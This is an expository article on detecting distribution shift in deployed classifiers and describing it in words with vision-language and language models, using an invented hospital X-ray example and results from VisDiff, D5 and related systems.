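# Describing distribution shift in natural language with vision-language and language models

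## What a shift alarm reports and what it leaves out

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning system's reference data, on which developers validated it, and its deployment data, which it receives in use over some chosen period. Good results on the reference data are the main reason to trust the system, so operators run statistical tests that compare the two datasets and raise a shift alarm when the datasets no longer appear to come from the same distribution. These tests are well understood and need little computation, but their output is a number. Since 2022, researchers have been building systems that instead describe the difference in words, using short statements that are true of more items in one dataset than in the other. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) does this for texts, and *GSCLIP*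 (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) does it for images.

Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developers validated the classifier on images from the hospital's old X-ray machines. In spring, the hospital buys machines from another manufacturer and also takes over the patients of a nearby geriatric clinic. In June, the shift monitor raises an alarm.

This hospital is invented, but its problems are common. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a study of software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays, reports that a statistical monitor flagged sudden changes in manufacturer and patient age, each at P < 0.001. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran monitors over 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario.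 Their combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's overall accuracy score barely changed.

*CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for chest X-ray classifiers, starts from three questions hospitals ask: whether the model still works as expected, what is causing the change, and whether it is time to intervene. The June alarm is not enough to answer any of them.

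### Covariate, label and concept shift

X is an image and Y is its correct label, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y∣X)P(X) = P(X∣Y)P(Y). The usual classification sorts shifts by which of these factors changes (*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, 2025).

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | At the hospital |
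|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | Older patients arrive, but an image that showed pneumonia before still shows it |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | A bad winter doubles the share of patients with pneumonia, which looks as it always did |
| Concept shift, or concept drift | P(Y∣X) | P(X) | Radiologists adopt a stricter rule for what counts as pneumonia |

A real change can fit more than one row of the table. The geriatric patients are older and may also have pneumonia more often. *Causality matters in medical imaging* makes a finer distinction between acquisition shift (scanner, resolution, protocol) and population shift (age, sex, habits). In one of its examples, which resembles the hospital case, developers train a prostate-cancer model on high-resolution scans of mostly younger patients, and clinicians then use it with ordinary scanners on patients of other ages. Both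 shifts occur together, and the model may also have wrongly learned that image quality predicts cancer.

The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. When only the prevalence of a disease has changed, lightly recalibrating the classifier's outputs is often enough. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the same recalibration can badly harm the classifier's performance when the images have changed for another reason. A new scanner can also push the outputs in the same direction as a rise in disease, so an operator who sees more positive predictions in June cannot tell from them which has happened.

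### How a monitor arrives at a p-value

Most image monitors compare vectors, because raw pixels are too many and too noisy. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, and images with similar content tend to get nearby vectors. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the general method, which is to reduce each image to a vector and then run a two-sample test on the vectors. The test's null hypothesis is that both collections come from the same distribution.

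A common statistic for this purpose is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a measure of closeness between two vectors a and b, for which Rabanser and colleagues use

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

where σ is the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The value is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant pairs. Then

MMD² = (average κ within the reference data) + (average κ within the deployment data) − 2 × (average κ between the two).

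If the collections overlap completely, an image is on average as close to images in the other collection as to images in its own, and the terms cancel. If the collections have drifted apart, the last term shrinks and the statistic grows.

A permutation test can show whether the difference between two sets of images is larger than chance would plausibly produce, and it requires no theory of X-rays. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) computed an approximate MMD between 200 reference images and 200 new ones. They then pooled the 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputed the statistic. They did this 999 times. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1000, so it can't be lower than 0.001. A monitor raises its alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05.

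The shuffling changes only which collection each image is assigned to. A p-value of 0.001 therefore means that the old and new images differ, in whatever the embedding encodes, by more than chance would easily produce. It does not measure the size of the change. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, but with 4,000 images it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered their monitor, while patients over 65 required a 30% increase, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

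What a test detects also depends on which vectors it compares. Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on the classifier's outputs caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of sexes on chest X-rays. Tests on general image features were much better than output tests at detecting these changes, but worse at detecting changes in prevalence.

The June alarm could therefore have come from the new machines, the older patients, an outbreak of influenza or a software update that crops the images. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of attribution, because a fault in the data pipeline and a lasting change in the population produce the same symptom in the monitor, though the first calls for a repair and the second perhaps for retraining.

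Some tests also help identify the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence of the disease, resample the reference images to match it, and test again. If the difference disappears, prevalence explains it. If it persists, the images themselves have changed, whether or not prevalence has too. This distinction can keep an operator from making the wrong recalibration. But the test classifies both new machines and older patients as covariate shift, so someone still has to look at the images to tell them apart. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that people still do much of the investigation, although software does most of the detection.

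### From pictures to words

Three kinds of model make it possible to hand part of that investigation to a machine.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known joint image-text embedding. It has one network for images and one for sentences, and OpenAI trained the two together on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and a fitting sentence get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement. For an image vector e_x and a sentence vector e_s it is

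cos(e_x, e_s) = (e_x · e_s) / (‖e_x‖ ‖e_s‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Once a computer has stored the vectors of ten thousand X-rays, scoring all of them against "a chest X-ray with a pacemaker" takes one new sentence vector and ten thousand multiplications of vectors. CLIP can score sentences by the thousand, but it cannot write one.

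A captioning model takes a single image and produces a sentence or a short report about it. A language model can then read a small sample of captions from each collection and list the differences between the collections. The sample is small because no model at the time could reason reliably over thousands of images at once, as Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, which introduced the system VisDiff. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same reason in *RadDiff*, which describes a system for comparing chest X-rays. Both systems show the language model material from 20 images in each collection.

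Nearly all this work therefore uses a two-part design. A proposer generates candidate descriptions from a small sample. A verifier, which cannot generate descriptions but takes little compute to run, checks each candidate item by item on far more data.

### The task as a formula

Let v(x, s) stand for how well item x fits description s. The task is to find the s that maximises

Δ(s) = E_deployment[v(x, s)] − E_reference[v(x, s)],

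where E is the average over the data set named beside it. If v is 1 for a fit and 0 otherwise, Δ(s) is the prevalence difference: the share of deployment items that fit, minus the share of reference items that fit. Suppose 9% of the hospital's new images show a pacemaker against 4% of the old ones. Then "shows a pacemaker" has a prevalence difference of 0.05. Swapping the two data sets turns up what has become rarer. If v is a cosine similarity, Δ(s) still ranks sentences, but it is a gap between average similarities and no longer a share of anything.

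The description task's formula is similar to the alarm's. MMD can also be defined as the largest gap in average value that any function from a certain family of smooth functions can produce between the two collections. A computer can evaluate the function that produces this gap on any image, but the function doesn't come with a description in words. The description task also looks for a gap in averages, but it allows only functions that measure how well a sentence fits an image. A change that no short sentence captures, such as a slightly different grain in the image noise, can therefore set off the alarm but leave the search with no description to find.

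The description with the highest Δ(s) also may not be the one most useful to an operator. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same difference of averages to define a description's validity, but add relevance as a separate criterion. In their example, which compares the writing style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays, "achieves higher scores" is valid but useless. At the hospital, suppose the new machines leave a dark border on 95% of images and the old ones did so on 2%. "Has a dark border" then ranks first with a score of 0.93, while the pacemakers, the better clue to the older patients, score only 0.05. Both descriptions are true, which is why systems usually return a ranked list instead of only the top description. Zhong and colleagues also warn that their system finds correlations, not causes.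 This follows from the formula, which doesn't account for how the data came about.

### Explanations that do without sentences

A shift can also be explained without language, and it often makes sense to try that first. For data in tables, the standard practice is to compare the average of each column before and after the shift. The hospital can do the same with the fields stored with each image, such as age, sex, ward and machine model, and would notice if mean age had risen by eight years. But a mean can stay the same when two groups move in opposite directions, and many properties are not recorded in any column. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* argues that clinics may not routinely record image quality or accompanying illnesses, so a change in either can go unnoticed unless someone tests the images themselves.

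Word counts summarize a set of texts much as column averages summarize a table. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended them to images by captioning each picture and counting the words in the captions. Comparing the counts shows which words have become more common. This is useful for detecting changes in topic but can be misleading in radiology, where "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

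Another option is to show pictures. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old data from new and displayed the items it most confidently classified as new. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, learned four typical images, or prototypes, for each of two sets of mammograms and recognised breast density as the main difference. The prototypes did show this difference, but the researchers had built the two sets to differ in density, so they knew what to look for. A hospital technician looking at eight typical chest X-rays does not, and two technicians may interpret the same images differently.

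Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, explain a shift with a mapping that moves old data points to where the new ones lie. The simplest mapping adds the difference in means to every point. Others change only a few columns, or move each cluster of points by its own amount. For images, they suggest showing old pictures beside versions translated into the new style, and concede that this leaves more of the work to the operator. A mapping can also fit well but make no practical sense. Stein and colleagues applied the clustered version to census data on people with low and high incomes. It closed 87% of the distance between the groups, partly by changing the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people. In the hospital example, the data shifted in the spring because different people came in, not because patients changed sex or aged ten years.

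Some methods fall between a shift alarm and a full description of the shift. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) matches internal components of CLIP to concepts and tracks their activity over the years in a collection of car photographs. The activity correlated with the true share of yellow cars at 0.85 and with that of convertibles at 0.71. This works for a concept that someone has already chosen to track.

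A sentence can name a property that has no column in the data, and others can then check it. For example, "shows a pacemaker" is true or false of each X-ray, so a second person or model can go through the images and count how many show one. With a gallery of examples, viewers have to infer the property themselves, and it isn't written down for others to check. Sentences help most with images, because a single pixel or embedding coordinate means nothing to an operator by itself.

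### From alarm to action

There are five steps between the June alarm and a decision. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a poor choice of images at the start can lead to a sentence that is true but describes the wrong thing.

1. Select data: decide which deployment images to compare with which reference images, for instance all of June against the whole validation set, or only the cluster of images that looks most unfamiliar.
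2. Propose: caption a small sample from each side and have a language model write candidate descriptions, such as "shows a pacemaker" or "has a dark border".
3. Verify: score every candidate on many more images and discard those without a reliable prevalence difference.
4. Test for harm: find out whether the classifier makes more mistakes, or riskier ones, on the images that fit a surviving description.
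5. Act: recalibrate, retrain, repair the new machines' export settings, restrict the classifier's use, or record the change and carry on.

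## Generating candidate descriptions

A verifier can only score the candidate descriptions it is given. If none of them mentions pacemakers, the description the hospital receives won't either, however carefully the verifier scores the candidates.

A proposer narrows the search, because there are too many possible sentences to compute Δ(s) for each one. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10³² strings of eight words, nearly all of them nonsense, and checking them at a billion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Numerical optimisation methods don't help much either, because they improve a solution in small steps, and no small change to "shows a pacemaker" makes it slightly more like "shows a catheter". Zhong and colleagues considered optimising a vector of numbers and then translating it into words, but they expected trouble because many different vectors work about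 equally well and the result depends heavily on where the search starts. GSCLIP fills in fixed templates, which makes the search finite but limits it to properties that somebody thought of in advance.

One way around the problem is to give a language model some examples from each side and have it guess what distinguishes them. Its guesses are at least plausible sentences, but its input length is limited. In 2022, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, accepted 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, enough for about ten short texts.

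### Five texts from each side

Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system works on texts. At the hospital, these could be the radiologists' reports, with those on the validation images as reference data and those from June as deployment data.

The system first chooses which texts to show the proposer. The two collections overlap, so a report picked at random from June may look just like an old one and reveal nothing about the difference. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, to predict which collection each text came from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They drew samples from the top 5% of each collection, the top 20%, and the whole collection. The narrower samples make the difference easier to see, but they also exaggerate it, since a property of the top 5% may be rare in the rest.

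GPT-3 then completes a prompt that contains five texts from each side and ends with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without constraints, GPT-3 tended to produce completions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This completion makes two claims, the second about a whole group, but the verifier can only check a single claim against individual texts. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words like "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop. Ten random draws at each of the three levels, with two completions per draw, gave them 60 candidates.

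The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It reads one text from each collection and answers whether the first fits the description better than the second. Let V(s, x₁, x₀) be 1 if it answers yes for deployment text x₁ against reference text x₀, and 0 if it answers no. The score for the pair is

½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

Asking the question in both orders cancels any bias towards yes, because a model that always outputs yes scores 0.5. The average over 400 random pairs estimates how often the description would let a reader tell which text came from which collection. This differs slightly from the prevalence difference, which is based on judging each item separately. The system returns the five candidates with the highest averages.

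Nobody had trained GPT-3 to propose such descriptions, and no training data existed. Zhong and colleagues collected 302 descriptions, ranging from shallow ones ("contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence") to political ones ("supports universal healthcare"). They used GPT-3 to generate texts that fit each description, and crowdworkers removed those that did not fit. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not.

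The researchers tested the system on 54 text-classification tasks in which people had already described the positive class in words. The system compared positive with negative examples, and the researchers rated its top five descriptions against the human ones without knowing which version of the system had produced each of its descriptions.

| Version of the system (2022) | Same meaning as the human description | Close | Share of the 54 tasks |
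|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, tuned, re-ranked | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, tuned, re-ranked | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, untuned, re-ranked | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, untuned, no re-ranking | 4 | 0 | 7% |

Re-ranking alone increased the number of tasks the smaller model solved from 4 to 17, so the untuned model often generated a good description that was not selected without re-ranking. Adding tuning nearly doubled that number. A control version that could only repeat the 302 training descriptions solved 10 tasks, so the tuned models were probably not mostly repeating their training descriptions.

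The 76% figure assumes that a reader looks at all five descriptions. When only the first description was judged, the best version matched or came close in 32 tasks (59%) and had the same meaning in only 13 of those. But some of the recorded failures were arguably successes. In one task, the human description was "contains subjective opinions", and the system's answer, "is a review of a movie", got the lowest rating. The people who made that dataset had taken the subjective half from film reviews and the objective half from plot summaries. Several later researchers had used it as a test of subjectivity without noticing this.

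Zhong and colleagues also compared the system's descriptions with a person's. One of them read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia text, wrote a description of each cluster, and then picked the best of the system's five descriptions for it. Based on crowdworkers' judgements, the system's chosen descriptions separated a cluster from the other text with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the person's. Because a person made the final choice, the 0.80 is closer to a result for a person and a machine together.

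The same system described shifts between language datasets. SNLI and MNLI are both collections of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. The system's description of SNLI relative to MNLI was "describes a picture", and SNLI's sentences do come from image captions. For another such dataset, designed to stress numerical reasoning, it produced "contains a higher number of number words". When it compared two sets of paraphrases, it produced "talks about a news story more" for the one from Twitter and "contains a question" for the one from the website Quora. All of these descriptions are correct, but the origin of each dataset was already documented, and counting question marks would have revealed the last difference. The two datasets in each pair also differ far more than the hospital's two groups of patients, since most of June's patients resemble those of the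 year before.

### Three ways to show images to a language model

VisDiff applied the design to images in 2023. The models available to Dunlap and colleagues took one image at a time, so they tried three methods of getting two groups of images into a single prompt. Each method produces ten candidates from 20 random images per collection, and three rounds with fresh samples give 30 candidates for the verifier.

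The caption proposer uses BLIP-2 to caption each of the 40 images, then gives the captions to GPT-4, which lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of one group. Much of the prompt specifies how to word these concepts, because CLIP will score each one against images and so each must read like a caption. For example, GPT-4 should write "baby animals" instead of "presence of baby animals", and "vehicles" instead of a list of cars, trucks and boats.

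The grid proposer pastes the 40 images into one picture of four rows and ten columns, with one collection in the top half and the other in the bottom half. A model that accepts images then gets this picture and the same instructions. Dunlap and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input, and the smaller open model LLaVA-1.5.

The subtraction proposer works on embeddings. If f(x) is BLIP-2's embedding of image x, it computes

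d = (mean of f over the deployment sample) − (mean of f over the reference sample)

and passes d to the part of BLIP-2 that normally turns the embedding of one image into a caption. There is a close link here to the shift monitor. If the monitor measured closeness with the plain product κ(a, b) = a · b, its MMD² would be the squared length of this same vector d. The subtraction proposer is an attempt to read out in words the direction whose length such a monitor reports.

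### VisDiffBench

To compare the three, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. In 37 of the pairs, one set contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and the other contains altered versions of the same kinds of object, such as sketches, toys or scenes in fog. For the other 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers took the top 100 images for each phrase from Bing. An easy pair is dogs versus cats playing in a park, and a medium pair is SUVs versus sedans on a road. The hard pairs include salmon versus tuna sushi, and men wearing Rolex versus Omega watches.

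Acc@k is the best score among a system's top k descriptions for each pair, averaged over all pairs. GPT-4 compares each description with the true difference and gives 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On 200 descriptions, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of four human raters. The table gives Acc@1 and then Acc@5, always with CLIP as the verifier.

| Proposer (2023) | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet variants |
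|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, read by GPT-4 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| Grid, GPT-4V | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Grid, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Subtraction, BLIP-2 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

Dunlap and colleagues chose captions for the final system because they did best on the hard pairs and cost less than GPT-4V. They write that captions beat the alternatives by a large margin, which is true for LLaVA-1.5 and subtraction but hard to reconcile with the GPT-4V results. GPT-4V had higher Acc@1 than captions on the easy pairs and the ImageNet variants, and it trailed by only 0.04 on the 50 hard pairs, equivalent to two full matches.

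Shrinking 40 pictures into one grid destroys fine detail, while a caption includes only what the captioning model picks out. The system missed the difference between cupcakes topped with buttercream and cupcakes topped with fondant because the captions were too generic. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures, as when it proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption". Longer captions did not help. Acc@1 on the hard pairs fell from 0.61 with BLIP-2's captions, which averaged 41 characters, to 0.51 with LLaVA-1.5's, which averaged 391. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered Acc@1 only from 0.61 to 0.60.

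Showing the language model more captions improved accuracy on the hard pairs up to 20 per side, after which accuracy declined. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the decline to information getting lost in the middle of a long prompt. Running extra rounds with new samples worked better than adding captions, though the gains levelled off after three.

On VisDiffBench's hard pairs, the proposer accounts for most of the performance. Taking GPT-4's candidates in the order it wrote them, without a verifier, gave scores of 0.54 and 0.68, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 with CLIP as the verifier. But VisDiffBench makes the proposer's task easy. Nearly every image in a set shows the property in question, so most images in any sample of 20 will show it too.

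A perfect score isn't a realistic target either. Three people per pair wrote down the differences they saw, usually one or two each, and the official answer was among them 76% of the time.

For the hospital, the benchmark's more serious limitation is that it mostly covers differences in objects, styles and actions. Dunlap and colleagues note that it lacks differences in position, size and image quality, which a new X-ray machine may change.

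### Why subtraction handles clipart but not cats and dogs

The subtraction proposer scored a respectable 0.68 on the ImageNet variants but did very badly on the medium and hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the kind of difference between the sets. If embeddings simply added up, a clipart picture of a chair would have the embedding "chair" plus "clipart". When one set contains clipart of many objects and the other contains photographs of the same objects, the objects would cancel in the subtraction, leaving d as roughly "clipart", which the captioning model can put into words.

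If one set shows cats in a park and the other shows dogs in a park, the park cancels out and d is "cat" minus "dog". No picture has an embedding like that, and no English phrase describes it. The right answer is "cats", but the model would have to ignore the subtracted "dog" to produce it. Most of VisDiffBench's web-image pairs swap one thing for another in this way, while the ImageNet variants mostly add something.

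The hospital's spring images contain both additions and swaps. Pacemakers and dark borders are additions, because images without them have nothing in their place. The change of manufacturer is a swap, because the new machine's look replaces the old one's in each new image. On this account, subtraction might name the pacemakers but produce gibberish about the machines.

### Telling the proposer what matters

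None of these proposers is given the user's reason for asking. In the hospital example, most of a proposer's ten candidates may describe the dark borders, while the operator wants to know about the patients.

D5, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the user's goal to the prompt. The prompt describes the two collections, who the user is and what they want to understand, and it includes random samples from both collections. D5 prompts the proposer repeatedly with new samples until it has 60 candidates.

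SynD5 is a set of 300 artificial problems built to measure the effect. For each problem, a language model writes two collections of texts that differ in two ways, chosen from topic, genre and language. One is the difference the user asks about, and the other is a decoy. If the user asks about topic, for example, one collection might be largely about sport and entirely in English, and the other largely about art and entirely in French. The decoy applies to every text, while the difference the user asked about applies to between 60% and 100% of them. A system that ignores the goal will tend to answer "is in English", which is true but counts as wrong.

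With GPT-4 as the proposer, a goal in the prompt and a verifier, the top description was correct in 27% of problems. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier and 5% without either. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 12%, 2%, 4% and 1% under the same four conditions. Without a verifier, the system picked one of its candidates at random, so the 8% measures how good a typical candidate is. It is not comparable to VisDiff's figure of 0.54 without a verifier, which used the proposer's own ordering.

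Even 27% is low, but the marking was strict. Another language model, Claude, had to judge the answer equivalent to the true difference, and a merely similar answer got no credit. The decoy was also deliberately made stronger than the true difference. A shift at a hospital can easily be like this, though, with a conspicuous technical change alongside a subtler change in the patients.

Zhong and colleagues also tested goals on real data. They took 100 problems from a collection of 675 that ranges from airline reviews to doctors' notes, and had text-davinci-003 write two candidates for each with the goal and two without. Three of the researchers rated all 400 for relevance without knowing which had been written with the goal. With the goal, 79% of candidates were fully relevant and 12% were irrelevant, compared with 52% and 32% without it. The raters agreed only moderately, but each one's ratings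 showed that candidates were more relevant with the goal.

Giving the proposer a goal can also hide changes. An operator who asks only about patients may never learn that the new machines crop the images, and after an alarm nobody knows yet which kind of change to ask about. It seems sensible to run the proposer once without a goal and then again for each kind of change that would call for a different response. VisDiff's three rounds of ten candidates take little enough compute to repeat.

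Goals also do little to prevent repetition, which can fill a list of candidates with paraphrases of one difference and crowd out others. D5 sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as one complaint about "rude and unprofessional" airline staff and another about staff who were "rude and unhelpful".

The proposer can also be trained on the verifier's scores. Zhong and colleagues tried this with the open model Flan-T5 on small groups of texts, tuning it on its own highest-scoring candidates. The automatic validity score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but validity as judged by crowdworkers rose only from 0.07 to 0.10, so most of the apparent gain came from fitting the verifier's scoring rather than from producing more valid descriptions.

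### Models that read hundreds of images at once

Proposers used small samples because models could not take in more, but that limit has risen considerably. *Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026) gives the current maximum as 3,600 images per request for Google's Gemini, 1,500 for OpenAI's models and 600 for Claude. Claude's limit is six times its earlier one, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A hospital that takes 1,500 chest X-rays in June could put all of them into one Gemini request, along with 1,500 older ones, so it is unclear whether the proposer still needs a small sample.

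In *Visual Chronicles*, Deng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied how New York and San Francisco changed between 2011 and 2023, using 20 million Street View images of each city. In an early attempt, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro random batches of 8,000 images of New York and asked for trends. Even after merging the answers from several batches, they had fewer than ten trends, all of them extremely common changes such as scaffolding going up and coming down. The same model did well when shown a short series of pictures of one spot. It found 90% of the changes that people had marked, and 81% of the changes it reported were real.

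Deng and colleagues instead work from individual locations. Their system describes changes at one location at a time, producing about three million descriptions per city, then groups similar descriptions into proposed trends and checks each trend. It found 481 places where someone had painted the supports of a San Francisco overpass blue. They attribute the failure of the large batches to sampling, since 8,000 images are only 0.04% of the collection and a batch seldom shows the same corner twice. That explanation would not apply to a hospital that can fit a whole month of data into the prompt.

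Models also appear to use long series of images poorly, even when all the images fit. In the counting test of *More Images, More Problems?* (2026), every model's accuracy fell as the number of images rose from 2 to about 35. Berman and Deng showed open-weight models a series of frames with one letter in each and asked whether a short sequence had occurred. Most models did worse with 64 frames than with 16, and only one stayed above 70% accuracy at 64 frames, where guessing gives about 50%. Counting is closer to what a proposer needs to do than recalling an exact sequence, which is harder than noticing that one group contains more pacemakers.

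One response is to condense each collection before comparing them. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) summarises each set of images as a graph and gives VisDiff's proposer the two graphs instead of individual captions. This produced better descriptions in five of six comparisons on VisDiffBench's web images. RadDiff, the system for chest X-rays, keeps its samples small and runs its proposer iteratively.

Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what newer models change. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, they repeated VisDiff's comparison on traffic images using Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that accepts many separate images. Their benchmark has 320 pairs of image sets: 180 from web searches, 60 that they sorted by existing human annotations and 80 that they sorted with CLIP. Each image centres on one object, such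 as a pedestrian or a van, because a full street scene contains too many things to compare. As in VisDiff, each proposer sees 20 images from each set in each of three rounds.

An added version has no separate verifier. The model gets 100 images from each side in one prompt, and it both finds and ranks the differences. The table again shows Acc@1 and Acc@5.

| Method (2026, all with Qwen3-VL) | Web searches | Human annotations | Sorted with CLIP |
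|---|---|---|---|
| Images read directly, then verified | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Captions, then verified | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Subtraction, then verified | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| Single pass over 100 + 100 images | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

Reading images directly now works about as well as reading captions. Truetsch and colleagues credit newer models, which no longer need 40 images combined into one, and they find the direct method simpler and slightly cheaper. Their scores can't be compared with VisDiff's because they use different image pairs and a different model to grade the answers. Subtraction still performs much worse, as one would expect if the problem is the arithmetic rather than the quality of the model.

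An operator with a modern model would naturally try the single pass first. It can be orders of magnitude faster on large datasets, but it was less accurate on all three sources, even with 100 images per side instead of 60. The accuracy gap was small for the sets based on human annotations, where almost every image fits its label, and widest for the messier sets that CLIP had sorted. Qwen3-VL is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so a better one might narrow the gap.

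A stronger reason for caution comes from an experiment in which Truetsch and colleagues swapped half the images between the two sets of a pair, so that both had the same mixture and there was no difference to describe. The single pass still returned the original difference in 35% of cases. They suggest that the model detects two kinds of image, such as pedestrians with and without hats, and reports the contrast as a difference between the sets. At the hospital, the same mistake would present a long-standing mix of patients with and without pacemakers as a change in June. In the two-stage versions, the verifier averages each candidate's score over every image in each set, so the averages are equal when the sets have the same mixture.

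## Checking candidates against all the data

Averaging over every image protects against false descriptions only if v(x, s), the score for how well image x fits description s, is reasonably accurate. A verifier can compute this score from a joint image-text embedding, from the answer to a yes/no question about the image, or from the answer to one about its caption. Dunlap and colleagues built and compared all three for VisDiff.

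### Three ways to score an image

The embedding verifier uses the cosine similarity from a large open-weight version of CLIP. The image-question verifier prompts LLaVA-1.5 with each image and a question about whether the image contains the candidate. For the caption-question verifier, BLIP-2 writes a caption for each image. Vicuna-1.5, a language model that does not receive the image, then answers whether the caption contains the candidate.

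Suppose the hospital wants to check 30 candidates on 1,500 X-rays from June and 1,500 from the validation set. In the table, N is the number of images and M the number of candidates.

| Verifier | v(x, s) | Model passes | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | cos(e_x, e_s) | N + M | 3,030 |
| Image questions | 1 if the answer about x is yes, otherwise 0 | N × M | 90,000 |
| Caption questions | 1 if the answer about c is yes, otherwise 0 | N + N × M | 93,000 |

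The embedding verifier reuses its stored vectors, while the question verifiers run a model on every pair of image and candidate. If a radiologist suggests a 31st description, the embedding verifier needs one more pass and the question verifiers need 3,000 more.

Once the images have captions, a text model can check each candidate against them, but it can only confirm what the captions mention. If BLIP-2 writes "a chest X-ray of an elderly man" for an image with a pacemaker, Vicuna has no basis for saying that the image shows one. VisDiff's prompt partly compensates for vague captions by encouraging a loose reading. In one of its worked examples, the caption "a smartphone in the forest" counts as a yes for "an ipod in the forest". Reading captions that loosely would also make it harder to distinguish a pacemaker from an implanted defibrillator.

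### Ranking candidates by AUROC

With yes/no scores, the verifier can rank candidates by prevalence difference. CLIP's similarities have no natural cut-off between images that fit a description and images that don't, so VisDiff ranks candidates by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deployment image scores higher than a randomly chosen reference image, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every deployment image scores higher than every reference image, and 0.5 when neither set tends to score higher. Below 0.5, the description fits the reference data better.

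Suppose three reference images score 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25 for "shows a pacemaker", and three deployment images score 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine deployment-reference pairs in which the deployment image scores higher. The deployment images with 0.27 and 0.30 score higher than all three reference images, which gives six such pairs. The one with 0.24 scores higher than the reference images with 0.20 and 0.22 but lower than the one with 0.25, which adds two. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

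For yes/no scores, AUROC and prevalence difference contain the same information:

AUROC = ½ + Δ(s)/2.

The pacemakers' prevalence difference is 0.05, so even a perfect yes/no verifier gives them an AUROC of only 0.525, compared with 0.965 for the dark border. A true and useful description can therefore have a low AUROC, and an operator who discarded everything below 0.6 would miss the pacemakers.

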